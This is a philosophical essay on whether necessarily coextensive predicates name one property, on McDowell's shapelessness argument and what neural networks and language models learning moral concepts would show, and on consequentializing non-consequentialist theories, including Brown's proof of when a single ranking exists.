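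Moberger discusses a counterexample from Derek Parfit that does not involve geometry. Two is the only even prime number, and it is also the positive square root of four. Parfit thought that these are two different properties. Streumer replies that "Two is the positive square root of four" does not seem to ascribe a property to the number two. It does read more like a statement of identity. Properties that nothing could have are a harder case for him. "Is a round square" and "is a triangular square" apply to nothing in any possible world, so they are necessarily coextensive, yet a round square and a triangular square would be impossible in different ways. A defender of the principle could say that these predicates ascribe no property.

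Moberger also considers theories that are necessarily true if they are true at all. If utilitarianism were a true theory of this kind, the principle that necessarily coextensive predicates name the same property would imply that being utilitarianism and being the correct moral theory are one property. That sounds wrong even to someone who thinks utilitarianism is correct.

### A machine that counts angles

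Elliott Sober (1982) tried to get beyond intuitions about triangles by imagining a machine. As Marshall describes it, the machine has two detectors in a row. The first passes a wire along only if the wire forms a single closed figure with straight sides. The second passes a straight-sided wire along only if it has exactly three angles. This second detector is sensitive to angles and not to sides, because it would pass an open zigzag of four segments, which has three angles, but stop the same zigzag if it were closed into a four-sided figure, which has four.

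Somebody feeds in a triangular wire, and it passes through both detectors and comes out. Sober thinks it came out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it was one with three sides. If only one of these caused the output, they are different properties, even though no figure could have one without the other.

Marshall denies that Sober has found the cause. When the wire is in the angle detector, only its three angles matter. Its being closed and straight-sided is as irrelevant at that stage as its being blue. When the wire first enters the machine, its being closed and straight-sided does matter, as does its having three angles. But Marshall argues that these two facts then cause the output together, which is not the same as one combined fact causing it alone. Someone who insists that the combined fact is a cause would still have to show that the combination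 with angles is a cause and the combination with sides is not. Marshall thinks they could do this only with some other argument against the principle.

Does the machine show that there are two properties, or only two mechanisms? Suppose we build another machine with the same first detector, followed by one that counts sides. The two machines always give the same output, because only closed straight-sided figures get past the first detector, and these have as many sides as angles. If we remove the first detector from both and feed in the open zigzag, the angle counter passes it and the side counter stops it. The machines do work differently, and anyone who has to repair or modify them needs to know which is which.

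However, the difference in Sober's machine is between counting angles and counting sides. "Has three angles" and "has three sides" already ascribe different properties under Jackson's principle, because an open zigzag can satisfy one without the other. It doesn't follow that being a triangle is two properties. Sober's machine is good evidence that perfectly matched devices can have different mechanisms, but much weaker evidence against Jackson's principle.

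### Objections from ethics

Majors has an objection that does not depend on triangles. He holds that we must be able to pick out a property of a given kind in the vocabulary of that kind, as physicists pick out electrons in the vocabulary of physics. He argues that we cannot pick out moral goodness in descriptive vocabulary, because we need moral knowledge to decide which descriptions to put on Jackson's list. Adding the finished list to our descriptive vocabulary as a new word would not help, because we could make any property descriptive that way.

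Jackson could reply by distinguishing how we compile a list from what is on it. A wine merchant may need her palate to decide which bottles to recommend, but the list she prints contains only names and years. But Majors also says that the members of a descriptive kind must have something descriptive in common, and this reply doesn't address that version of his requirement.

Stratton-Lake makes a similar demand. He grants the identity principle for the sake of argument but objects to what Jackson infers from it. A green circle and a red square both satisfy "is green or square", but they do not resemble each other in that respect, because only the circle is green and only the square is square. If right acts have nothing in common but their rightness, then "is right" and Jackson's list may well ascribe the same property, but that property is not descriptive. Stratton-Lake draws a parallel with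 Henry Sidgwick, who found no sensation common to the enjoyment of food, art and philosophy, and thought that these feelings were alike only in being desirable. If Sidgwick was right, "is pleasant" and "is a desirable feeling" ascribe the same property, and that property is evaluative.

Suikkanen goes after the principle with Leibniz's law, which says that if x and y are identical, they share all their properties. Properties have properties too, as redness has the property of being a colour. Non-naturalists typically claim that rightness has three properties that fitting Jackson's list lacks:

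- We can know by reflection that an act is right once we know a few relevant facts about it, but to know that it fits the list we would need a vast empirical survey.
- A few features of an act make it right, while every feature counts equally toward its fitting one of the complete descriptions.
- Rightness bears on what to do by its very nature.

Streumer replied in correspondence that these are features of our concept of rightness. Suikkanen thinks this is a category mistake, because the concept isn't what justifies acts. Streumer's reply seems to answer the point about knowledge, since what we can know without looking may depend on how we think of a thing, as with the Morning Star and the Evening Star. It works less well against the claim that certain features make an act right, because that claim is not obviously about our concepts.

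Suikkanen concludes that Jackson's argument can't persuade a committed non-naturalist. Someone who believes that rightness has these special features already has a reason to reject the principle. If Jackson has independent arguments that rightness lacks them, he can use those arguments directly and doesn't need the principle.

Jackson's other arguments are not very strong. One is that a separate moral property would be idle, because if we know that an act would kill many people and save nobody, we can decide against it without checking for an extra property. Suikkanen answers that the property Jackson identifies with rightness is equally idle, since nobody needs to hear that an act also fits a list of all possible right acts. Jackson also asks why only some descriptive properties should have a distinct moral partner. Majors compares this to geology, where it is no mystery that only some sets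 of physical properties correspond to a geological property.

#### Right because of what?

McNaughton and Rawling's argument depends on the word "because". Suppose a circumstance gives someone a reason to do something exactly when doing it there would increase happiness. On Jackson's conception, being a reason is a set of triples (circumstance, person, act) drawn from all possible worlds. The triples in which the act would increase happiness form the same set, so there is only one property. Suppose also that Anne could read to Betty, which would please them both and have no bad effects. It seems that Anne has a reason to read *because* it would increase happiness. If so, McNaughton and Rawling say, having a reason and increasing happiness are distinct properties, even if they are necessarily coextensive.

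Supporters of the principle can reply that "because" often reflects the order in which we explain things rather than a relation between two properties. We might say that the liquid in a glass is water because it is H₂O, although most philosophers think that being water just is being H₂O. Stratton-Lake, who rejects Jackson's conclusion, suggests another reply. A utilitarian who identifies rightness with maximising happiness cannot say that an act is right because it maximises happiness, since explanation, unlike identity, is asymmetric. But the utilitarian could say that the act is right because of the particular things that would make particular people happy.

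Suikkanen distinguishes the "because" in "grass is green or blue because it is green", where the link is only logical, from the one in "the act was right because it made others happy", which non-naturalists take to describe one thing in the world making another so. If happiness and rightness stand in such a making relation, they cannot be identical. But much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether this relation exists beyond our ways of explaining things. McNaughton and Rawling admit that they have no positive theory of properties, and that the debate may end with each side simply finding the other's view incredible.

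#### What moral claims state

Parfit objected that normative and descriptive claims always report different facts. According to McNaughton and Rawling, he distinguished three possibilities for two equivalent claims, such as "she has a reason to do this" and "her doing this would increase happiness". The claims might mean the same, report one fact in two ways, or report two very different facts.

One argument that necessarily coextensive predicates can name different properties is what Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, calls the triviality argument. A utilitarian who says that acts which maximise happiness are right seems to tell us something important. If rightness were the property of maximising happiness, she would only tell us that acts with a certain property have that property.

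The usual reply is that "water is H₂O" is also informative. The blog post *Information and Necessarily Coextensive Properties* (2012) says that an identity claim needs two properties to be informative. A commenter, Alex, objected that an identity claim about two properties would be false. They could both be right. "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" is about one planet, but it is informative because the planet has two features, visibility at dawn and visibility at dusk. Similarly, "rightness is maximising happiness" might be informative because it tells us that the property of maximising happiness also fills the role that folk morality gives to rightness. Jackson's moral functionalism allows for this. A follower of Parfit would probably answer that learning what fills a role doesn't yet tell us what to do. Brooks, a naturalist, argues that the triviality argument fails.

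### How Streumer ends up with no normative properties

Given how Jackson constructs his list, the following four claims cannot all be true.

1. Some acts have normative properties, such as being right or being wrong.
2. There can be no normative difference without a descriptive difference.
3. Necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property.
4. Normative properties are not descriptive properties.

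Jackson gives up claim 4, and Hattiangadi doubts claim 2. Majors rejects claim 3, as do McNaughton and Rawling. Streumer keeps claims 2, 3 and 4 and gives up claim 1.

Streumer agrees with Jackson that if there were normative properties, they would be descriptive. But if rightness were a descriptive property, it should be possible to say which one, and Streumer argues that every attempt to do so fails, including Jackson's. Normative properties would therefore have to be both descriptive and not descriptive, which is impossible. He concludes that all judgments that something is right, good, or a reason are false, because they ascribe properties that do not exist.

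As Stratton-Lake explains, this implies that we have no reason to do, want or believe anything, and so no reason to believe Streumer's theory. Streumer accepts this. He thinks we can't believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it, so nobody can believe his theory. He counts this in the theory's favour because it lets him explain why every alternative seems more plausible to us.

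Streumer also has an argument that uses the identity principle without supervenience. If a simple theory like utilitarianism were true, "is right" would be necessarily coextensive with "maximises happiness", and by the principle rightness would be a descriptive property. But whether rightness is descriptive surely cannot depend on which moral theory is true, so it must be descriptive whichever theory is true. Stratton-Lake objects that the nature of rightness can depend on which theory is true. G. E. Moore once argued that to be right just is to produce the best outcome. If Moore had been correct, no theory that allows a right act to produce a worse outcome could be true.

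According to Stratton-Lake, if the rest of Streumer's argument is sound, we must reject either the principle or our belief that rape is wrong, and the sensible choice is to reject the principle. This seems correct, because the principle rests on economy and on contested intuitions about what a way of being is, and these are much less certain than the belief that rape is wrong.

The comments under *Information and Necessarily Coextensive Properties* contain a related complaint. Once we accept that normative properties would have to be non-natural, any that exist would be clear counterexamples to the principle that necessarily coextensive predicates name the same property, so a sceptic cannot use that principle to show that there are none. Streumer can reply that he supports the principle on general grounds, without looking at moral cases, but then he has to rely on the examples of triangles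 and tomatoes again.

Moberger adds that only some of those who deny that anything is right or wrong can use the principle. Suppose someone holds that rightness and wrongness exist but that nothing could have them. "Right" and "wrong" would then apply to the same things in every possible world, namely none, so by the principle rightness and wrongness would be the same property. Streumer avoids this result because he says that neither property exists.

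### What this means for Models A and C

Models A and C have logically equivalent rules, but A's is stated as objections to an act and C's as conditions under which the act is permissible. If necessarily coextensive predicates name the same property, the two rules ascribe the same property, and any difference between the models is in their concepts or mechanisms.

Two models that agree on every possible case can still fail in opposite ways after the same damage if their mechanisms differ. Suppose engineers build the two models as circuits. One wire in A carries a signal whenever someone breaks a promise, and the corresponding wire in C carries a signal whenever nobody does. If A's wire stops carrying signals, A's verdicts no longer depend on promises but are otherwise unchanged. If C's wire stops carrying signals, the condition about promises is never met, so C classifies every act as wrong.

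If the principle fails, A and C might ascribe different properties, but its failure wouldn't show that they do. They do if properties are structured like sentences, because C's rule has more negations. But then even swapping the two clauses of A's rule might produce a new property, which is hard to believe. Majors's contrast between sides and angles doesn't distinguish A from C either, since both rules are about harm, consent and promises. A and C probably ascribe the same property on any sensible way of counting, unless a plain statement explains its double negation and is never explained by it.

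The more serious possibility is that A and C ascribe the same property and it is not wrongness. If A's rule were correct in every possible case, then according to McNaughton and Rawling, an act would be wrong because it met A's conditions, so meeting them would not be the same thing as being wrong. A model with a perfect record might be tracking a descriptive property that always accompanies wrongness.

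No verdict could reveal which of two necessarily coextensive properties a value model tracks, and the same difficulty arises for people. Suikkanen notes in *Non Naturalism and Reference* that for every non-natural property non-naturalists posit, there is a natural property that necessarily goes with it. Non-naturalists must therefore explain what makes the human word "wrong" refer to one and not the other. People's verdicts cannot settle this, because both properties fit them perfectly. If people do track wrongness itself, something other than their verdicts must make this so, perhaps how they reason about wrong acts or how such judgments guide what they do. A non-naturalist who claims that a value model tracks only the natural property would have to show that the model lacks this further feature.

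## Whether someone without a moral concept could learn where it applies

A value model that matches every human verdict might still lack people's moral concepts, but perhaps no learner could match every verdict without those concepts. John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that someone who does not share a community's evaluative point of view may be unable to work out how its moral words apply to new cases. If he is right, a long run of correct verdicts on new cases would be evidence that the model had acquired something of that point of view.

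### Thick concepts and the outsider

McDowell's argument is easiest to follow for thick concepts such as "cruel", "brave" and "tactful", which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a firefighter brave describes how she acted in danger and praises her for it. "Wrong" and "good" are thin concepts, because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* starts from Bernard Williams's remark that thick concepts "seem to express a union of fact and value".

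Such a union is awkward for non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare responded by splitting the meaning of a thick concept into two parts. On their view, someone who calls an act cruel is saying that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, A, B and C, and disapproving of it because of them. Croom points out in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that, if this is so, people could master the concept without evaluating anything. They could learn to spot A, B and C and apply "cruel" to the right acts even if they felt nothing about cruelty.

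McDowell doubted that there need be any A, B and C. He accepted that acts cannot differ morally without differing descriptively. But he argued that however many cruel acts we list in descriptive terms, those terms may give us no way to pick out all the cruel acts and nothing else. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness". A moral concept is shapeless if its instances have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms.

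Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the examples that philosophers have used to make this view attractive. Margaret Little's examples are kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. Each can be cruel, while a spinal tap is not, even though it hurts more than some of them. In Simon Kirchin's example, a child badly wants some chocolate. Not sharing it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing it might be kinder after all if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks further facts could keep changing the answer indefinitely.

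The outsider in McDowell's argument can observe everything the insiders observe and hear which acts they call cruel. She describes those acts only in non-evaluative terms and does not try to engage with the concerns behind the word. Debbie Roberts argues that if cruel acts matched some non-evaluative classification, this outsider could learn to mimic the insiders' use of "cruel". Roberts finds it implausible that she could, and offers shapelessness as the explanation. Her judgment is an intuition about what a very patient observer would fail to do, so it is weak evidence for shapelessness.

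Väyrynen points out that even the claim people find plausible here is ambiguous. It may mean only that no non-moral classification is part of the meaning of "cruel". Moral inquiry could still discover one later, as a utilitarian claims to have discovered what all wrong acts have in common. Or it may mean that there is no such classification to discover. Only this stronger claim would imply that an outsider could not succeed however much evidence she had, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against it.

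The outsider's difficulty also arises outside ethics. McDowell took his argument from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, and thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that pupils acquire when they learn the rule. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, observe that tin openers are physical objects although physics has no such category. Väyrynen adds pain and some biological structures, and infers that shapelessness has much less to do with value than its supporters assume. These examples also make the intuition about outsiders easier to doubt, because image classifiers learn to label household tools from pixel values without any information about what the tools are for.

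### The argument from learning

In 2000, Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that moral concepts cannot be shapeless. Their opponents were moral particularists, who deny that morality consists of principles connecting descriptive features with verdicts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline:

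1. People learn a moral term from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which people latch onto and recognise in the new cases.
4. Moral terms apply to acts because of what the acts are like descriptively.
5. So the acts that a moral term applies to share a descriptive pattern, though it may be enormously complex.

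This asks for more than the endless list of descriptions in Jackson's earlier argument, because a list need not have any pattern that a learner could use. Suppose cases have twenty yes/no features, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) possible cases. If a coin toss had decided each verdict, there would still be a list of the cases judged wrong, but a pupil who had memorised a thousand verdicts would do no better than chance on the rest. People do much better than chance on new cases, so their verdicts must have some regularity.

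The third premise can hold even if the examples share no single feature. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except being games, and resemble each other only in overlapping ways. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if the first and second games share feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃, then all four have the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". They think people can recognise a new game because they have picked up a pattern of this sort, whether or not they can put it into words.

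Jackson, Pettit and Smith support the fourth premise by describing how a verdict changes as we learn more descriptive facts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. People also expect each other to justify different verdicts on similar acts. For example, those who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't oppose spectacles. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, they argue, then in calling them all "right" we would be responding to a mess of unrelated features.

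Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, had already addressed the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted that we might learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that the instances must be alike in a way that only a believer in principles can allow. Tsu reports that Dancy appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins. This suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature that every bird has. Tsu adds a similar proposal by John Horty, that competence consists in knowing defaults, such as that birds fly, and what defeats them, such as being a penguin. The story of the broken promise fits Horty's proposal quite well.

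These replies work well against the idea that learners must find a feature common to all instances, but they give less support to the claim that there is no pattern. Model B, which returned "wrong" when h − k + 2p was at least 1, gave that verdict in five of the eight cases of harm, consent and broken promises. The five share no single value of harm, consent or promise-breaking, but a short formula picks them out. "Close enough to a typical bird" could work in the same way, if we can say in descriptive terms what closeness is and how much is enough. Horty's defaults would also amount to a pattern if there were a complete descriptive list of what defeats them.

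Tsu's own counterexample is jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. He dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial a pattern to be worth denying. The pattern may be trivial as a theory of jade, but it is all a learner needs. A mineralogist who had never seen the point of valuing jade could use it to sort new stones perfectly. To defend shapelessness, Tsu needs a word that people apply consistently but that an outsider couldn't learn to apply from such a simple pattern.

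His better objection is that "similar" means nothing until someone says how to measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and unlike on others, and so are kicking a dog and forgetting an invitation. McDowell can say that insiders find these acts similar because of their shared interests and feelings. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, whereas a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why anyone would call them pious. The foreigner could probably predict the verdict on the next dance, but would find it harder to predict which acts other than dancing are pious.

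Tsu calls his defence limited because it only removes this argument against the claim that moral concepts are shapeless and doesn't establish the claim itself. That seems right. The argument's weak point is in its first two premises, which are about people. Children do learn "cruel" from a modest number of examples, but they are not outsiders, because by the time they learn the word they have been teased and left out, and minded it. Their success shows that cruel acts have a pattern for creatures who mind such things, but it doesn't show that the same examples would be enough for a learner who had never minded anything.

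### A network that judges Jack and Jill

Tsu also reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has stated such a pattern even for games. Trained neural networks make this objection less persuasive. The philosopher Paul Churchland regards moral skill as a kind of pattern recognition. People can see at a glance that someone is frustrated, though they can't say which arrangement of eyes and mouth shows it. Churchland thinks they recognise moral situations in much the same way, through vast numbers of connections between neurons that experience has gradually adjusted, rather than by applying rules.

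Both sides can appeal to neural networks. Dancy suggested that they might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. A network also shows how a learner could learn a pattern it cannot state, which is what Jackson, Pettit and Smith needed to explain.

In work published in 2013, Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building a small network and looking inside it. Every case involved two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom killed the other or allowed the other to die. Guarini completed the descriptions from a list of six motives and eight consequences, such as self-defence, revenge, or freedom from an imposed burden. The network had 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which was trained to produce 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. It received each case one phrase at a time, and another 24 units stored the hidden units' previous values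 so that the network could combine each new phrase with the earlier ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

Each case gives the hidden units 24 values, which we can treat as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini had not told the network which cases resembled each other, but after it was trained on verdicts, the direction in which the points varied most separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case toward the impermissible side, and self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

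Judith Jarvis Thomson, in an argument about abortion, imagined that you wake up attached to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to return "permissible" when someone allows another person to die to escape such a burden, and "impermissible" when someone kills to escape one. The training set had 4 cases of each kind and the test set had 33, and the network returned the intended verdict on all of them. Yet one of the killings was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones when he measured its position among the hidden units.

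Guarini's measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely a group of points is spread in each direction. If a group is wide from east to west but narrow from north to south, a point five miles east of its centre may be an ordinary member, while a point five miles north is well outside. Guarini had no evidence that people judge moral similarity by this measure, and he was willing to replace it with a better one. The result is also less paradoxical than it sounds, because the output unit only has to put a boundary between the two groups, and a point on one side can still be closer, by some measure, to the group on the other.

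Guarini's explanation is that killing counted against an act throughout the network and escaping a burden counted in its favour, but their relative weights changed between the hidden units and the output. He tested this by presenting the two features separately. The network returned "impermissible" for a bare killing, which he had never directly trained it on. When he replaced the verb with a blank and kept the escape from a burden, it returned "permissible". He takes this as evidence against an extreme form of particularism, in which killing to escape a burden would count only as an indivisible whole.

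The network is not a very informative test of McDowell's argument, though, because Guarini had already decided which features of a situation to mention, while an outsider would have had to discover which ones mattered. Some of his phrases are also arguably moral, since calling people "innocents" or a burden "imposed" is already partly an evaluation.

### Learning the extension, stating the pattern, having the concept

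Suppose a much larger network, working from descriptions with no evaluative words, classified new acts as cruel or not cruel as accurately as the insiders. This would be good evidence that an outsider can learn the extension of "cruel", at least over cases like those in the test. It would be weaker evidence about all possible cases, since Kirchin's story of the chocolate suggests that some further fact could always change the verdict.

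A network that learned where a moral concept applies would also show, in one sense, that there is a pattern anyone can state. The network's weights are numbers and its operations are arithmetic, so anyone could in principle write out its whole procedure without using a moral word. If the procedure were correct in every possible case, McDowell would be wrong that there may be no non-moral way of grouping cruel acts together. His defenders could reply that the written procedure is not a real similarity between the acts, which Väyrynen's definition of shapelessness does require for a concept to have a shape. But then an outsider could perfectly predict where a shapeless concept applies, and Roberts's argument for shapelessness would fail because it depends on the outsider being unable to do so.

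To reason with a pattern, people need a shorter statement of it. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard surveyable if its length and complexity are limited, and in his later work he requires that it be usable as a premise in practical reasoning. "Killing counts against an act" is surveyable, but a list of everything that could cancel or strengthen that objection may not be. Guarini considers the possibility that a mathematical description of a network would reveal strong general tendencies even though no surveyable statement could cover all the exceptions. He doesn't claim this is true of his own network or of people. If it were true of people, particularists would be right that nobody could write morality down in usable principles, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right that morality has a pattern.

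A learner may know which cases a concept covers and still lack the concept. Guarini imagines someone who has learned that rape and slavery are both wrong but has never heard of autonomy. She may see nothing in common between them except that they are wrong. Once she learns what autonomy is, the two acts look much more alike to her, and the change may be sudden. Guarini admits that his network has no good way to make this change. It would need new training on cases whose descriptions mention autonomy, and a separate system to detect violations of autonomy that the descriptions don't mention.

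On Jackson's moral functionalism, someone with a moral concept must be able to sort cases correctly and also connect the concept with other moral concepts and with conduct. McDowell would add that she must see the point of grouping together the acts it applies to.

### Learning from what insiders write

McDowell's outsider hears the insiders' verdicts, so a model that learns from those verdicts may still be in the outsider's position. How the cases are described to the model matters more. Someone could report that a man remarked on a woman's stammer, she said nothing, and his friends laughed, or could write that he humiliated her for fun. The second description already interprets the act, so a model trained on descriptions like it gets help that the outsider didn't have.

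Language models get a great deal of this help. They learn from novels, apologies, advice columns and arguments over whether a joke went too far. These texts show which acts people call cruel, what they compare those acts to, which excuses they accept, and what they think the victim felt. Tsu quotes a passage by Stanley Cavell that McDowell relied on, in which competent speakers share "routes of interest and feeling" and a sense of "what is similar to what else". A model could learn much of that sense of similarity from text. If it then applied "cruel" correctly to new cases, this would not count against McDowell's view, because the model would have learned from people who already had the insiders' point of view.

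Such a model is arguably an outsider, because it has a record of people's interests and feelings but doesn't have those interests and feelings itself. It has no experience of being teased or left out, for example. It might predict what people will call cruel much as a well-read anthropologist predicts which foods a community will refuse. But the anthropologist differs somewhat from McDowell's outsider, because she has tried to understand what the refusal means to the community, even if she would eat the food herself. McDowell's argument is about someone who makes no such attempt, and it gives no reason to expect that an observer who understands a point of view without sharing it will predict badly.

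A language model's success or failure with thick concepts would not settle whether McDowell is right, and a failure might only mean that the model had too few examples. A fairer test would be to train a model on insiders' verdicts about cases described without evaluative words, then test it on kinds of cruel acts absent from the training set. Someone would still have to decide which words are evaluative, and it is not obvious whether "teased" and "ignored" are.

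Learning what insiders call cruel also differs from learning what is cruel, because insiders can be wrong about their own concepts. Suppose a community sees nothing cruel in mocking people who stammer. A model that predicts the community's verdicts perfectly will label the mockery "not cruel". A member of the community might notice that the mockery has everything she objects to in acts she calls cruel, and change her mind without anyone correcting her. A model that reached the same conclusion despite its training verdicts would give better evidence of having the concept than one that matched them all.

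## Moral theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons

Two people can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about what makes them right. The classic example is in Plato's *Euthyphro* (10a–11b). Euthyphro has defined the pious as whatever all the gods love. Socrates challenges this definition without giving a counterexample. He asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

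Euthyphro answers that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. He also agrees that an act is god-loved because the gods love it, and not the other way round. Socrates points out that these answers don't fit the definition of piety as what the gods love. If "pious" and "god-loved" stood for the same thing, we could swap the words, and Euthyphro would be saying that the gods love these acts because they are god-loved. But the gods' love was supposed to explain why the acts are god-loved. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious acts without saying what piety is.

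This argument is compatible with the pious acts and the god-loved acts being the same acts in every possible situation. Someone who rejects hyperintensional distinctions between properties can object to substituting one term for the other, since the word "because" may be sensitive to how we describe a thing. But they would still have to tell Socrates whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

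The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a modern example. Theological voluntarists hold that acts are right because they accord with God's will. If a voluntarist also believes that God is perfectly good and therefore wills us to maximise happiness, she will reach the same verdicts as a utilitarian. But if she became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, and the utilitarian would not.

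### Rewriting a constraint as a ranking

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many of their opponents believe in constraints, which forbid a kind of act even when one such act would prevent several others. Suppose someone can stop five other people from each committing a killing, but only by killing one innocent person. A constraint against killing forbids this. If each killing makes an outcome worse by one point, killing the one person totals −1 and refraining totals −5, so a consequentialist who counts this way has to recommend the killing.

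Consequentializing a theory means finding a ranking of outcomes that, combined with consequentialism, gives the same verdicts as the theory. Jamie Dreier's method is to count whatever features of acts are relevant under the theory as part of the consequences. Here the relevant feature is who does the killing, so we can score a killing by the agent at −10 and each killing by someone else at −1.

| Scores | Who would commit the five killings | Killing the one | Refraining | Higher-ranked |
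| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every killing −1 | others | −1 | −5 | killing |
| own −10, others' −1 | others | −10 | −5 | refraining |
| own −10, others' −1 | the agent, later | −10 | −50 | killing |
| own present killing −10, any other −1 | the agent, later | −10 | −5 | refraining |

The second row gives the constraint's verdict using a ranking that is specific to one agent. A bystander who applied the same scores would count each of these killings at −1, and so would hope that the agent kills.

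The number −10 is also a substantive choice. If refraining would let others commit ten killings, the two options tie, and if it would let them commit eleven, under this ranking the agent must kill. People who think a constraint can be overridden when enough lives are at stake may accept some threshold, though some of them will want to say that killing then becomes permissible, not required. For an absolute constraint, no finite score is low enough. An infinite penalty would work here, but it would make killing two people no worse than killing one. Dreier suggests a "lexically prior" weight instead, so we compare the agent's own killings first and consider anything else only to break ties.

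In the third row, the five later killings would be the agent's own. Suppose a man knows that he will give in to a blackmailer next week and kill five people unless he kills one innocent person today. Most believers in the constraint think it still forbids today's killing, but refraining now totals −50. To restore the verdict, we have to give the heavy score only to a killing that the agent commits at the time of choice, as in the fourth row. But each of the five killings will count −10 next week, when he chooses whether to commit it. His ranking therefore changes between the two weeks, although he has learned nothing new and his moral theory is the same.

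S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks a non-consequentialist can reasonably find such values too odd to accept. The usual defence of agent-dependent scores is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. That may explain why the man's own killings should matter more to him than other people's. It is less obvious why his killings today should matter more to him than his killings next week, for which he will be just as responsible.

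### Can every theory be rewritten?

Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Dreier defends the same claim. One general method, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, ranks the outcome of each act the theory permits above the outcome of any available alternative it forbids. This guarantees that the verdicts match in every possible world. Like Jackson's list of wrong acts, the ranking is built from the verdicts, so nobody could use it to discover them.

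Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that the method has limits. He tried to make things easy for consequentializers. For example, he understood consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right and not about why they are right. He required only that a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, should put the permissible options at the top of every choice. The ranking must be complete, so that it compares any two worlds, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Brown showed that a theory fits some ranking of this kind if and only if it meets three conditions:

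- *Agent neutrality*: if two agents have the same options, the same ones are permissible for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A theory with such a ranking meets the conditions because everyone shares the ranking, any finite set of options has a top-ranked option, and if y ranks below x, then y is never top-ranked when x is available.

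Conversely, suppose a theory meets all three conditions. Define x as at least as good as y if x is permissible when x and y are the only options. This ranking is complete because at least one of any two options must be permissible.

To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. Then in a choice between x and z, x is wrong and z is permissible. By dominance, x is also wrong in the choice among all three. If y were permissible there, dominance would make x wrong in the choice between x and y, contradicting the first assumption. So y is wrong too. If z were permissible there, dominance would make y wrong in the choice between y and z, contradicting the second assumption. So all three options are wrong, which is a dilemma.

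The last step is to show that the permissible options in any choice are the top-ranked ones. If an option is wrong, some other option is permissible, and by dominance the wrong option loses to the permissible one in a choice between the two. A permissible option can't lose to any alternative in a choice between two, because dominance would then make it wrong in the larger choice too. By agent neutrality, the same ranking works for everyone.

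Some familiar theories fail these conditions. Satisficing utilitarianism, for example, permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. Given options with 100, 80 and 120 units, it permits 100 and 120 but not 80, because 80% of 120 is 96. If we replace the 120 with 60, it permits both 100 and 80. No single ranking fits both choices, because 100 would have to rank above 80 in the first and equal to it in the second.

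Absolute prohibitions can fail the second condition, since someone may face a choice in which every option violates one of them. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible and therefore outside his claim.

The constraint against killing fails agent neutrality. If I commit a killing in one world and you commit one in another, the constraint requires each of us to choose the world where the other does it. Brown admits that agent neutrality would have no force if no two agents could ever choose between the same possible worlds. Consequentializers already accept that each agent needs a separate ranking, so this alone won't trouble them. But Brown argues that separate rankings don't give us a single thing, the good, that everybody should maximise. If we multiply all the scores in your ranking by a thousand and leave mine alone, no verdict changes for either of us, so the verdicts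 don't determine how bad your killing is for you compared with how bad mine is for me.

This is a good objection to the claim that believers in constraints were maximising the good all along. It doesn't affect the claim that a ranking for each agent can reproduce those believers' verdicts, and Portmore and Dreier need only that claim to show that the verdicts match.

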